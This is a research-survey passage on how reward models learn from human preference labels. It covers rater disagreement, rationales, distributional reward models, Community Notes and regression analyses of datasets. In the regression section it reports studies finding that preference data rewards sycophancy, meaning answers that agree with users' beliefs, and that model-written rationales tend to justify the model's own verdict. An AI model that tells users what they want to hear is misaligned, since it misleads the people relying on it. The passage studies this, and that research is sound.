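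Wang and colleagues also took their training rationales from HelpSteer3, so the two successes are not fully independent. They differ from the HelpSteer2 experiment in several ways that could explain the better results:

- The HelpSteer2 model had to reproduce raters' sentences, including wording that had nothing to do with the choice, while the later models could use their own words.
- The HelpSteer2 experiment compared writing a rationale with writing nothing. The later ones compared two models that both wrote critiques, and only one of them earned a reward for matching human reasons.
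- The later experiments had several times as many human rationales, and these were shorter and followed stricter rules.
- The later Alibaba models could already reason at length before answering. This can matter a great deal: when Wang and colleagues trained reward models to write critiques on HelpSteer3, without using its rationales, one that started from a reasoning model scored 82.7% on RM-Bench and one that did not scored 72.5%.

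The experiments changed all of these at once, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. The results are still compatible, because training a judge to copy human explanations can work poorly even if those explanations are useful for checking it.

None of these methods checks whether the human was right. Suppose the training data contained the second invented rationale, which rejects the blunt answer over its date even though the date is correct. With λ set to 0.5, a model that repeated this false complaint would earn 1.5. A model that chose the warm answer for its kindness would earn 1, and one that chose the blunt answer because 1980 is correct would earn 0. A developer can avoid this by checking factual complaints before training and removing the false ones, along with any labels that depend on them.

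### Rationales written by a model

Human rationales are expensive, so some developers have a language model write them instead. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, gave a model a prompt, two responses and the label, and asked it to explain why the chosen response was better. They added the result to Direct Preference Optimization, which skips the reward model:

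loss = −log P(chosen over rejected) − γ × log P(rationale, given the prompt and the choice)

The first term is the usual one, and the second, weighted by the constant γ, trains the model to produce the rationale. The method reached the same performance with as little as a third of the data. With equal data, it raised the win rate against the model from before preference training by 8 to 9 percentage points. The trained models were also less likely to be long-winded or invent facts.

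These gains make model-written rationales a reasonable training aid, but the rationales are not evidence of why raters chose as they did. The model is shown which response won and has to justify it. Given a label from a rater who misremembered the smallpox date, it might praise the warm answer's tone without mentioning the date, or it might defend 1977. Just and colleagues argue that a rationale is most useful when it strongly predicts the preference, but a rationale written by a model that has seen the label will nearly always predict it. A developer who coded such rationales to find out how often factual errors decided a choice would be counting the model's guesses about the raters' reasons.

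A model's explanation of its own choice is not much more reliable. When language models in *PRIMEAPE* disagreed with the human label, 65.8% of their rationales still supported the model's verdict. A rationale that supports its verdict is therefore no sign that either is correct. Wu also told fifteen models that they had chosen the response they had actually rejected. Nine of them almost always objected if they could see their earlier reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim in 1.5% of cases when it could see its reasoning, but in 51.7% when it could see only its choice.

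Developers should also be careful about showing model-written rationales to raters, for instance as drafts to edit. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that arguments written by a language model for or against an answer changed how plausible people found it. A rater who starts from such a draft may adopt the model's choice and reasoning, and the dataset would then record both as the rater's own.

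## What disagreement between raters shows

Disagreement between raters doesn't reliably separate facts from taste, because raters often split over facts and often agree about taste. A developer who sorted a dataset by counting votes would need only several labels for each pair, with no extra questions or rationales, but would misclassify some pairs by treating unanimous ones as factual and split ones as matters of style or values.

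### Why raters split

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines split votes in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It counts a pair of answers as diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. HelpSteer2's raters scored each answer separately, so the paper treats a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong one. Preferences diverged in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, including pairs that NVIDIA left out of its public release because raters disagreed so much. Raters strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

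The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then tested the list on another 50 pairs from each dataset. Many pairs had more than one cause, so each column of the table adds up to about 160%.

| Cause | What differs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
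| Underspecified task | Which reading of the prompt the answer follows | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Quality of a poem or other creative text | 14% | 22% |
| Errors | False statements or garbled output | 14% | 24% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge the answer assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Two kinds of refusal | How the model declines | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Caution about a risky request | 16% | 0% |
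| Answering or refusing | Whether the model helps at all | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model says it is unable to help | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. The table supports this for length and format. But errors in the answers contributed to the disagreement in 14% of diverging pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, or 5% to 6% of all pairs in each. Zhang and colleagues suggest that raters find such errors hard to detect or differ over how much they matter.

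The true share may well be higher, because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers instead of asking the raters. If a long answer contained a false date that the researchers also missed, they would have attributed the disagreement to verbosity. The three researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, and with samples this small, the 14% could easily be 8% or 20%.

Disagreement caused by an underspecified task is neither factual nor a matter of taste. For example, one user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One answer described the server's virtues in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Raters who disagree about these answers may have understood the request differently, and a clearer prompt could end the disagreement without changing anyone's beliefs or tastes.

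### What a vote count can hide

Vote counts can be very misleading. Suppose four raters judge each pair of answers, and one answer in the pair contains an error. Raters who notice the error always reject that answer, and the others pick at random. The table shows how often all four would agree.

| What decides the choice | Chance that one rater picks the more popular answer | Chance that all four agree |
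|---|---|---|
| An error that nine raters in ten notice | 95% | 81% |
| A taste that nine raters in ten share | 90% | 66% |
| A false memory that leads eight in ten to pick the wrong answer | 80% | 41% |
| An error that two raters in ten notice | 60% | 16% |
| A taste that divides raters evenly | 50% | 13% |

When few raters notice an error, their labels split almost the same way as when they are evenly divided on a matter of taste. A developer who treated only unanimous pairs as factual would lose most of the hard-to-spot errors, which a model most needs to learn about. The remaining pairs would still include many that reflect popular tastes and some where the raters all misremembered a fact.

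Condorcet's argument implies that more raters would help with the seldom-noticed error, where the majority of 101 raters is right about 98% of the time, but not with the false memory. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), which describes Twitter's system of user-written fact-checks, warns that large groups may approve misleading notes that fit their existing beliefs, but does not measure how often this happens.

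### Asking raters to look again

Raters can resolve some of their disagreements themselves by reviewing their reasons. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried this on a simpler task than comparing answers. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could give more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, they saw all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

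The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation for it. The table shows how agreement changed as they removed rejected explanations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Explanations kept | Agreement | Different labels per sentence pair |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Those that their own author still accepted | 0.50 | 1.50 |
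| Those that at least two of the other three annotators accepted | 0.69 | 1.28 |

When annotators reconsidered their labels, they found errors in 188 of the 500 sentence pairs (37.6%). The rate is probably higher than usual because the researchers had chosen pairs that earlier annotators disagreed on. Some disagreement remained after both kinds of check, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues regard it as legitimate variation.

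An annotator can reject their own explanation for a label while their colleagues accept it. In one example, a text stated that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and a second sentence put the price at up to $5. An annotator explained the pair as a contradiction but later rejected that explanation, because a low minimum price does not rule out a high maximum. Two of the other three annotators accepted it. Whether the label counts as an error therefore depends on whether the annotator's own judgement or the group's is used.

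In preference data, the second round would show raters one another's reasons. Suppose three people have judged the smallpox answers. Ana chose the blunt answer because 1977 is wrong, Ben chose the warm one because it is kinder, and Carla chose the warm one because she thinks 1980 is wrong. After reading Ana's reason, Ben may accept the correction and still prefer the warm answer. He and Ana then agree about the facts and differ only in how much weight they give them. Carla may realise her mistake, or she may insist on 1977, in which case someone has to look up the date.

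VariErr was not a proper test of Carla's kind of error, because its annotators needed little outside knowledge to judge the sentences. A second look catches slips much better than firm false beliefs. It also takes time: each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the two rounds to estimate how hard each item is and how far annotators differ in stable ways.

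The explanations also show that people can agree for different reasons. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, had a trained annotator sort VariErr's explanations into eight kinds of reasoning. When all four annotators gave the same label, the overlap between their kinds of reasoning averaged 0.76, where 1 means identical. It was still 0.50 for the most divided labels. In one case, two people read the sentences alike but disagreed about what the labels meant. Both pointed out that the first sentence didn't mention something, but one labeled the second sentence neutral and the other labeled it a contradiction.

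### Disagreements that are not conflicts

Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, had annotators classify the disagreements themselves. Three annotators had described what Reddit comments implied about a person or group, answering separate questions about who the comment was aimed at, what it claimed about them and whether the claim was negative. They then went back over their answers, corrected their own mistakes and sorted the disagreements into five categories:

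- *Error*: at least one annotator made a mistake.
- *Orthogonal*: the answers differ, but all of them are correct.
- *Conditional*: the disagreement follows from an earlier one.
- *Subjective*: the annotators read the comment differently, and each accepts the other reading as valid.
- *Disjunct*: none of these explanations fits, usually because one annotator rejects another's reading altogether.

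All three annotators had originally given the same answer for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted orthogonal answers (different answers that both fit the comment) as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective. In one orthogonal case, one annotator wrote that a comment accused the Belgian police of bad behaviour, and another wrote that it accused them of behaving badly compared with protesters.

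These figures come from only 47 English comments, on which the annotators had already agreed that there was something toxic to describe. The annotators also judged their own disagreements, and calling two answers "both correct" is more comfortable than admitting a mistake. The categories would still be useful for preference labels, where raters often record only a choice and every difference looks like a conflict. If one rater says "the date is wrong" and another says "the tone is kind", their reasons are orthogonal because both can be true. If one says "children still get the vaccine" and another says "children no longer get it", they contradict each other, and a developer should send the claims to a fact-checker.

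### Experts and crowds

When raters might be disagreeing about facts, it seems sensible to ask people who know more. Jha found that MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of the comparisons on which each group was unanimous. Expert knowledge may not explain all of those disagreements.

But two groups with identical knowledge and tastes could produce the same figure. Suppose that in every comparison, 80% of experts and 80% of crowdworkers prefer answer A. Two experts would both choose A 64% of the time and both choose B 4% of the time, as would two crowdworkers. When each pair of raters is unanimous, the two pairs would choose opposite answers 11% of the time by chance. To show that expertise matters, a researcher would also need to know how often two pairs of experts contradict each other.

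Jha's second dataset, which contains judgements by the creators of the MT-Bench benchmark and by experts they recruited, gives another reason for caution. Both groups were well qualified, yet they chose opposite winners in 8.5% of the 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous.

A developer could fact-check both answers in each of these reversals. MultiPref has about 265 of them, so this would cost roughly $45,000 at the rate Niwa and colleagues paid. If the crowd's choices contained more false statements than the experts' choices, the developer would have evidence for relying on experts. If both groups' choices were equally accurate, the reversals would probably reflect taste or chance.

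The choice of raters matters more for training models than for ranking them. Jha ranked six language models by the experts' labels and by the crowdworkers' labels, and got the same order both times because most of the differences averaged out. With ten models, he estimates an 86% chance that the two rankings would differ. A reward model learns from individual labels, so averaging protects it less. Jha also tested three open language models as judges, and they matched the crowdworkers' majority about 4 to 7 percentage points more often than the experts'. He could not explain why, so a judge's agreement with crowdworkers is weak evidence that it has checked the facts.

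### Asking the same person twice

A split vote may also come from raters with no settled view. Asking the same raters again can reveal this, but a single repeated pair shows little about any one rater.

A rater who picks at random makes the same choice twice 50% of the time, and a rater who picks the warm answer 75% of the time repeats their choice 62.5% of the time. A developer has to repeat many pairs to tell these two raters apart.

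Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, where participants scored answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which someone had scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They attributed these to four causes:

- In 25 cases, the rater had no real opinion. One person scored a standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.
- In 14 cases, the rater formed an opinion on the spot. Someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.
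- In four cases, the rater seemed to have misread the answer or misunderstood the task.
- In one case, the rater had a real view that was not yet settled.

The researchers selected these cases because the scores differed, so the cases cannot show how often people change their minds. The classification also depends on which subjects the researchers thought people could have opinions about. They attributed every inconsistency over generic content, such as greetings, to people having no opinion.

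A second dataset, PluriHarms, has no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores for prompts with similar meanings. When two prompts meant the same thing, the same rater's harm scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. Removing the least consistent raters from PluriHarms reversed 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm.

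The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistent ratings lean towards permissiveness. A ceiling effect could explain some of this, because a person who gives almost every prompt 95 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent raters might then also remove lenient raters whose views are real. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. It would not remove a rater who remembers 1977 and rejects the blunt answer every time, because that rater is consistent.

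### Reward models for divided raters

Developers usually reduce raters' labels to a majority vote or an average before training, so the reward model gets no information about how divided the raters were. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on HelpSteer2's average scores and measured the gap between its scores for the two answers in each pair. The gap was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 when raters had strong preferences on both sides, and 0.86 when most raters saw a tie. The model therefore favored one answer almost as strongly when raters were sharply divided as when they agreed. Training on every rater's label did not solve this problem.

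A language model acting as a judge was no less likely to name a winner when raters strongly disagreed. It named a winner in 73% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters agreed and in 76% of the pairs on which raters strongly preferred opposite responses.

One remedy is a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each answer. In the usual version, an answer has an average score m and a spread s, and raters' scores follow a bell curve. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

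P(rater picks A over B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Choices alone cannot fix both quantities, because doubling every average and every spread leaves the chance unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* removes this ambiguity with two yes-or-no questions about each answer.

Suppose raters say whether each smallpox answer is acceptable (a score above 0) and whether it is excellent (a score above 1). The share of yes answers to each question corresponds to a position on the bell curve, z₁ for acceptable and z₂ for excellent. The spread of the scores is then 1 / (z₁ − z₂), and their average is the spread times z₁.

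| Answer | Acceptable | Excellent | z₁ | z₂ | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 69% | 31% | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Blunt | 84% | 16% | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If raters only chose between these answers, they would split evenly. The extra questions show that the two answers have the same average rating, but that ratings of the warm answer vary twice as much as ratings of the other. They do not show why. Some raters may dislike gushing or may have noticed the wrong year.

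In the paper's experiments, the yes-or-no labels came from other reward models and AI judges, not from human raters. They raised the RewardBench accuracy of a small model trained on HelpSteer3 from 79.4% to as much as 83.8%. Some of that gain may come from the stronger models' opinions of quality, so the gain is not good evidence that the spread measures human disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues used the strength of each preference instead. Their model treats a score difference of less than 0.5 as a tie and one of more than 1.5 as a strong preference. These fixed limits also prevent the scores from being rescaled freely. They tested how often a model ranked a pair that strongly divided raters as more divisive than a pair they agreed on. Guessing would give 50%. Their model scored 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, while ordinary reward models scored between 40% and 49%. Their model could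 help a developer choose pairs for closer inspection, but it would miss many divisive ones.

### Separating shared and personal judgements

A wide spread shows that raters disagree but not who disagrees with whom. If the data include rater IDs, a model can also estimate what raters have in common and how each one differs. The best-known example is Community Notes, the current name of the fact-checking system that Wojcik and colleagues described. Users of the social network X write notes under posts that they consider misleading, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. For rater u and note n, the formula is

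predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is the rater's leniency. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the program estimates from the ratings. The last term raises the prediction when the rater and the note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The term i_n measures how helpful the note is after allowing for viewpoint. A note counts as helpful if i_n is at least 0.40.

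The fitting procedure penalises large values of μ, i_u and i_n five times as heavily as large viewpoint values, so it attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can. A note therefore needs support from raters with different viewpoints to get a high i_n. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) uses the same penalties for i_u, i_n and the viewpoint values. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X still uses a single scale for viewpoints.

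Wojcik and colleagues tested the formula in surveys of Twitter users. In one survey, people who saw notes chosen by the formula were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by a simple vote, which required 84% approval, reduced agreement by 22%. In a later and larger survey, the formula's notes reduced agreement by 26%. These results show that the notes persuaded readers, but not that the notes were true.

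The same formula applies to answers. Suppose one group of raters likes warmth, another likes brevity, and no rater in either group knows when smallpox ended. Suppose also that the warmth group is at +1 on the viewpoint scale and the brevity group at −1, that μ is 0.5, and that all raters are equally lenient. If we ignore the penalties, an answer's shared score i_n is the average of the two groups' approval, minus 0.5, and its viewpoint score f_n is half the difference between the two approval values.

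| Answer | Approval, warmth group | Approval, brevity group | Shared score | Viewpoint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, gives 1977 | 80% | 40% | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Blunt, gives 1980 | 40% | 80% | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| Confident, gives 1977 | 80% | 80% | +0.30 | 0 |
| Hesitant, gives 1980 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The formula handles the difference in taste well. If four raters in five belonged to the warmth group, overall approval would be 72% for the warm answer and 48% for the blunt one, but their shared scores would still be equal. However, the shared score measures common opinion, and the confident false answer scores highest because both groups like confidence and neither knows the date. Suppose the raters then look up the date, and three-quarters of those who approved of the answers with 1977 change their minds. The shared scores of those answers fall to −0.35 and −0.30, below both correct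 answers. This improvement comes from the fact-check, since the formula has not changed.

Even the shared scores depend on which rater position counts as zero, and the ratings don't determine which position is neutral. Adding 1 to every rater's position and subtracting f_n from every shared score leaves all the predictions unchanged. In the example, this puts the brevity group at 0 and the warmth group at 2. The blunt answer's shared score becomes +0.30 and the warm answer's becomes −0.10, so the brevity group's taste now looks like the shared view. In practice, the penalties on large numbers set the zero, and they can place it closer to the larger group.

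### Looking for personal tastes in real data

Community Notes gives each rater one position on one scale. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, allow for more kinds of difference. Their method starts from an embedding e, the list of numbers by which a pretrained reward model represents a prompt and answer. The score that user u gives the answer is

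r_u = e · V(w + d_u)

V contains several directions in which answers can differ, w holds the weights all users share, and d_u holds how user u's weights differ from those. A user who dislikes what most people like can have a negative total weight.

If the data are rich enough, users' choices can identify each user's overall direction, V(w + d_u), but not the separate directions in V, because mixing those and adjusting the weights to match gives the same predictions. The division between shared and personal weights again depends partly on the penalties, since adding an amount to w and subtracting it from every d_u changes no prediction.

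Eldagla and colleagues first tested the method on 60 artificial users with known tastes. Each user's own direction predicted 91% of that user's choices, while a single direction for everyone predicted 52%. They then found no reliable benefit from the personal weights on PRISM and Community Alignment. In Community Alignment, removing the weights changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. For new users, personal weights learned from five choices made predictions slightly worse.

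People may still have different tastes. When the researchers planted artificial tastes in the PRISM data, the method detected them, but real tastes may be weaker or may depend on the subject. The pretrained embedding may also leave out the qualities people differ on. But a developer should be wary of calling the unexplained choices in such a dataset personal taste, because some may be slips, missed errors or random picks.

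The number of labels per person also matters, because individual habits are real but hard to see in one judgement. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise which of VariErr's four annotators had written a label and explanation. It was right 57.3% of the time from a single example, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96.4% of the time with 50 examples averaged together. The program may have recognised the annotators' writing as much as their reasoning.

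A developer who wants to predict the choices of new users has the opposite need. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, derive a limit on how far a reward model's average loss on its training labels can differ from its loss across the whole population. For m raters with n labels each, the limit is roughly proportional to

√((W / n + B) / m)

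W is the average variation in loss within one rater's labels, and B is the variation between raters. Collecting more labels per rater reduces only the W term, while adding raters reduces both terms. If W and B are equal, 100 raters with 100 labels each give a limit about seven times as high as 10,000 raters with one label each. A sensible compromise is to collect a few labels from many people and have a small panel judge many pairs, some of them twice.

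The shared direction predicted 70.5% of new choices in Community Alignment, compared with 63.6% for the pretrained reward model. To examine what it rewards, Eldagla and colleagues compared it with directions for eleven named qualities, each derived from answers that a language model had written to differ in that quality. The part of the shared direction that the pretrained model lacked was weakly linked to confidence, fluency, formatting, helpfulness and diversity, though the link with diversity disappeared when a different language model wrote the examples. Still, a model of shared preferences would pick up a common liking for confident prose, and Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most of the errors in authoritative answers. A developer who treated the shared direction as a measure of truth could therefore reward a tone that makes errors harder to notice.

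## Finding out what an existing dataset rewards

Most preference datasets contain only prompts, answers and choices, and nobody can go back and ask the raters for their reasons. A developer can still look for qualities that chosen answers have more often than rejected ones. The usual method has four steps:

1. List qualities that might matter, such as truthfulness, politeness and length. These are the features.
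2. For each pair, record +1 if answer A has more of a quality, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they are about equal.
3. Fit a logistic regression, which finds the weight for each feature that best predicts the choices.
4. Read the weights, or coefficients. Each one works like a lead in Bradley–Terry score: an answer that is ahead on that feature alone wins 50% of the time if the coefficient is 0, and 56% if it is 0.24.

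This adds more terms to the weighted sum of truth, style and values. Hosking and colleagues' regression on marked errors worked similarly, but people supplied its features. In most of the work below, a language model supplies them, which makes it practical to analyse large datasets.

### Qualities left out of the regression

A coefficient describes the effect of one feature when the other features in the regression are equal. If the regression omits a quality, the effect of that quality shows up in the coefficients of the features that tend to accompany it. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

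Suppose every pair contains one true and one false answer. Raters pick the true one 90% of the time and ignore tone. In 80% of pairs, the true answer is also the more confident one. The confident answer then wins 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and a regression without a truth feature will estimate a strong preference for confidence.

| Features in the regression | Coefficient on confidence | Coefficient on truth |
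|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 1.05 | – |
| Confidence and a perfect fact-check | 0 | 2.20 |
| Confidence and truth labels that are right 80% of the time | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The last row is the most worrying. When one in five truth labels is wrong, the labels measure truth so poorly that confidence appears to matter just as much, although these raters never considered confidence. More data would make the 0.88 estimate more precise but would not correct it.

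Research on citations shows how much a feature's coefficient can depend on the other features in the regression. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where researchers compare two answers that cite scientific papers, and reports a small positive coefficient, 0.039, for the number of citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of the site's votes and also accounted for the variety of sources, the length and content of the answers, and which models wrote them. In this analysis, an answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one with more varied sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. Answers with more citations often draw on more sources, so the positive coefficient in the simpler regression may have reflected a preference for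 variety rather than quantity. The two analyses also used different selections of votes, which may explain part of the change.

### Truth and agreement in Anthropic's data

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to the helpfulness part of Anthropic's 2022 data. GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, including whether one was more truthful, more empathetic or more authoritative. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs not used to fit it. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%.

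A short list of named qualities can therefore predict choices about as well as a large neural network. The raters may not have chosen for those reasons, though, because a different list might predict equally well. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added four features to reward models for Anthropic's data, none of which measures truth: length, refusal, toxicity and similarity between prompt and answer. Prediction rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

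In the regression by Sharma and colleagues, doing better on any single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness raised that chance, as did agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences, one of the strongest predictors. The researchers repeated the analysis on six subsets of the data, and again leaving out one feature at a time to see how much a missing feature could affect the results. Agreement was always among the strongest predictors, though an authoritative tone was sometimes stronger.

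The researchers conclude that the data somewhat reward sycophancy, meaning answers that tell users what they want to hear. But the agreement feature covers more than flattery, because GPT-4 had to pick the answer that agreed better with the person's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". A vegan recipe for someone who asked for vegan food would count.

The raters in this dataset also wrote the prompts, so the user's beliefs were usually the rater's own. Suppose a rater writes that smallpox ended in 1977 and then rejects an answer that says 1980. The rejection counts as a preference for agreement in the regression, even though the rater was trying to correct what looked like an error. The coefficient on agreement therefore combines raters' taste for being agreed with and their mistaken attempts to correct facts.

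The truthfulness feature has a different weakness, which is that GPT-4 decided which answer was "objectively correct" without consulting a source. Sharma and colleagues checked some of its labels by hand and argue that occasional mistakes matter little in a large dataset. The example with confidence suggests that they do matter, at least for coefficients.

Their regression also uses a prior that favours small effects, which pulls every estimate towards zero, most strongly for qualities that seldom differ within a pair. By a rough calculation, if GPT-4 saw a difference in truthfulness in only one pair in ten, the prior would almost entirely hide a true effect of 6 points. Comparing the coefficient on truthfulness with the coefficient on a quality that differs in most pairs is therefore risky.

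### How much severe errors matter

In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) separated errors by severity. They took about 5,200 votes from Arena, where users write a prompt and choose between two models' answers. The sample covered ten kinds of request, such as advice and creative writing, plus unsafe requests. GPT-4-Turbo assessed each answer on 28 properties, and a program measured length. To find errors, GPT-4-Turbo wrote its own reference answer, then listed each answer's mistakes as minor, moderate or severe. The researchers fitted a separate regression to the votes for each kind of request and did the same for the choices of 32 language models, including GPT-4-Turbo.

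The table shows how often an answer with fewer errors would win if everything else were equal, averaged over the kinds of request.

| Fewer errors of this severity | People | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| Moderate | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Severe | 62.9% | 76.2% |

People hardly reacted to minor and moderate errors. Li and colleagues describe people as less sensitive to these errors, but we can't tell from the figures whether they didn't care about the errors or didn't notice them. Users who noticed only about one in four severe errors, but rejected every one they noticed, would also produce the 62.9% figure.

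The comparison with GPT-4-Turbo is also unfair to people, because GPT-4-Turbo labelled the errors. Any mistake it missed is absent from the labels and probably did not affect its choices either. A person who rejected an answer because of that mistake would seem to have had some other reason.

Four of the researchers checked GPT-4-Turbo's labels for 50 pairs and agreed with 160 of the 188 errors it marked, but its categories could be inconsistent. In one example, a user wanted a day in Paris with vegan meals, and an answer wrongly described two restaurants as vegan bakeries. GPT-4-Turbo classed one mistake as a severe factual error and the other as a moderate contradiction of the request.

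When a prompt expressed an opinion, people favoured support for that opinion more than any other property. As in Anthropic's data, the opinion belonged to the person choosing between the answers. Admitting a model's limits was among the three least-liked properties in nine of the eleven groups of requests. People may have disliked the missing information rather than the honesty. An answer that says it cannot look up today's news usually also lacks the news, and the regression's measure of how much information an answer contains may not fully capture that.

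Li and colleagues also tested whether changing these properties changes people's choices. They told four models to write answers with either the three properties people liked most or the three they liked least, and two of the researchers judged the results on 80 prompts. Asking for the least-liked properties lowered every model's win rate by 2.5 to 20 points, while asking for the most-liked ones raised it by at most 3.75 points, or three prompts. The coefficients were therefore better at identifying what readers dislike than what they like, although the judges knew the hypothesis.

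### Letting the data suggest the features

A fixed list of features can miss qualities that nobody thought of. Movva and colleagues find features automatically in three steps:

1. They turn each answer into an embedding and subtract one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder reduces the difference to 32 features.
2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words. Another model labels 300 new pairs from the description alone, and the team drops the feature if these labels do not match its values.
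3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature affects the choice, allowing for the difference in length.

The first two steps don't use the raters' choices, so a developer can run them before paying for labels to see how the paired answers differ. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from one model prompted to express diverse values, and they differed more in content. Neither dataset can be used to learn raters' preferences about a quality that hardly varies within its pairs.

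The team analysed seven datasets: Arena, Community Alignment, PRISM, Anthropic's data, Reddit posts, PKU-SafeRLHF, and Tulu 3. The table shows some of the effects.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Anthropic | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
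| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

When the researchers read the examples behind the last effect, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts, so the omitted quality was relevance. A political explanation is unlikely because three-quarters of Community Alignment's raters placed themselves in the centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to penalise environmental advice even when a user wants it.

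The same method can show which tastes vary between people. On average, Community Alignment's raters preferred lists to paragraphs where a list was possible, but this preference varied far more between raters than any other, and an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A coefficient that varies this much between raters probably reflects taste, although a coefficient on truth could also vary because raters know different things.

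The features predicted choices with an average score of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. The gap was much larger for Anthropic's data, where the scores were 0.587 and 0.789. Movva and colleagues suggest that part of the gap may arise because the features don't capture whether an answer is correct for its prompt.

They had left out questions with objectively correct answers, and the method would have trouble detecting truth even with those questions included. Two answers about smallpox that differ only in the year they give, 1977 or 1980, have nearly identical embeddings, so no feature is likely to separate the true one from the false one. The absence of truth from the table therefore isn't evidence that raters ignored it. Borderline questions stayed in the data, so features such as giving a definite answer may also reflect some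 of the effect of truth.

This limit also affects what a developer can repair. In Arena, the refusal feature picked out pairs in which users had chosen a harmful answer over a refusal. The researchers reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety questions of the benchmark RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%), with no clear loss on other questions. Relabelling worked because refusals resemble one another and the researchers had decided which answer they wanted. False statements don't resemble one another in this way, so someone has to check them one by one.

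*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes what a dataset rewards using written principles instead of features. Given a pair and the rater's choice, a language model proposes rules that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each rule to the whole dataset, and the program keeps the rules that match the raters' choices more often than they contradict them. The final list is called a constitution.

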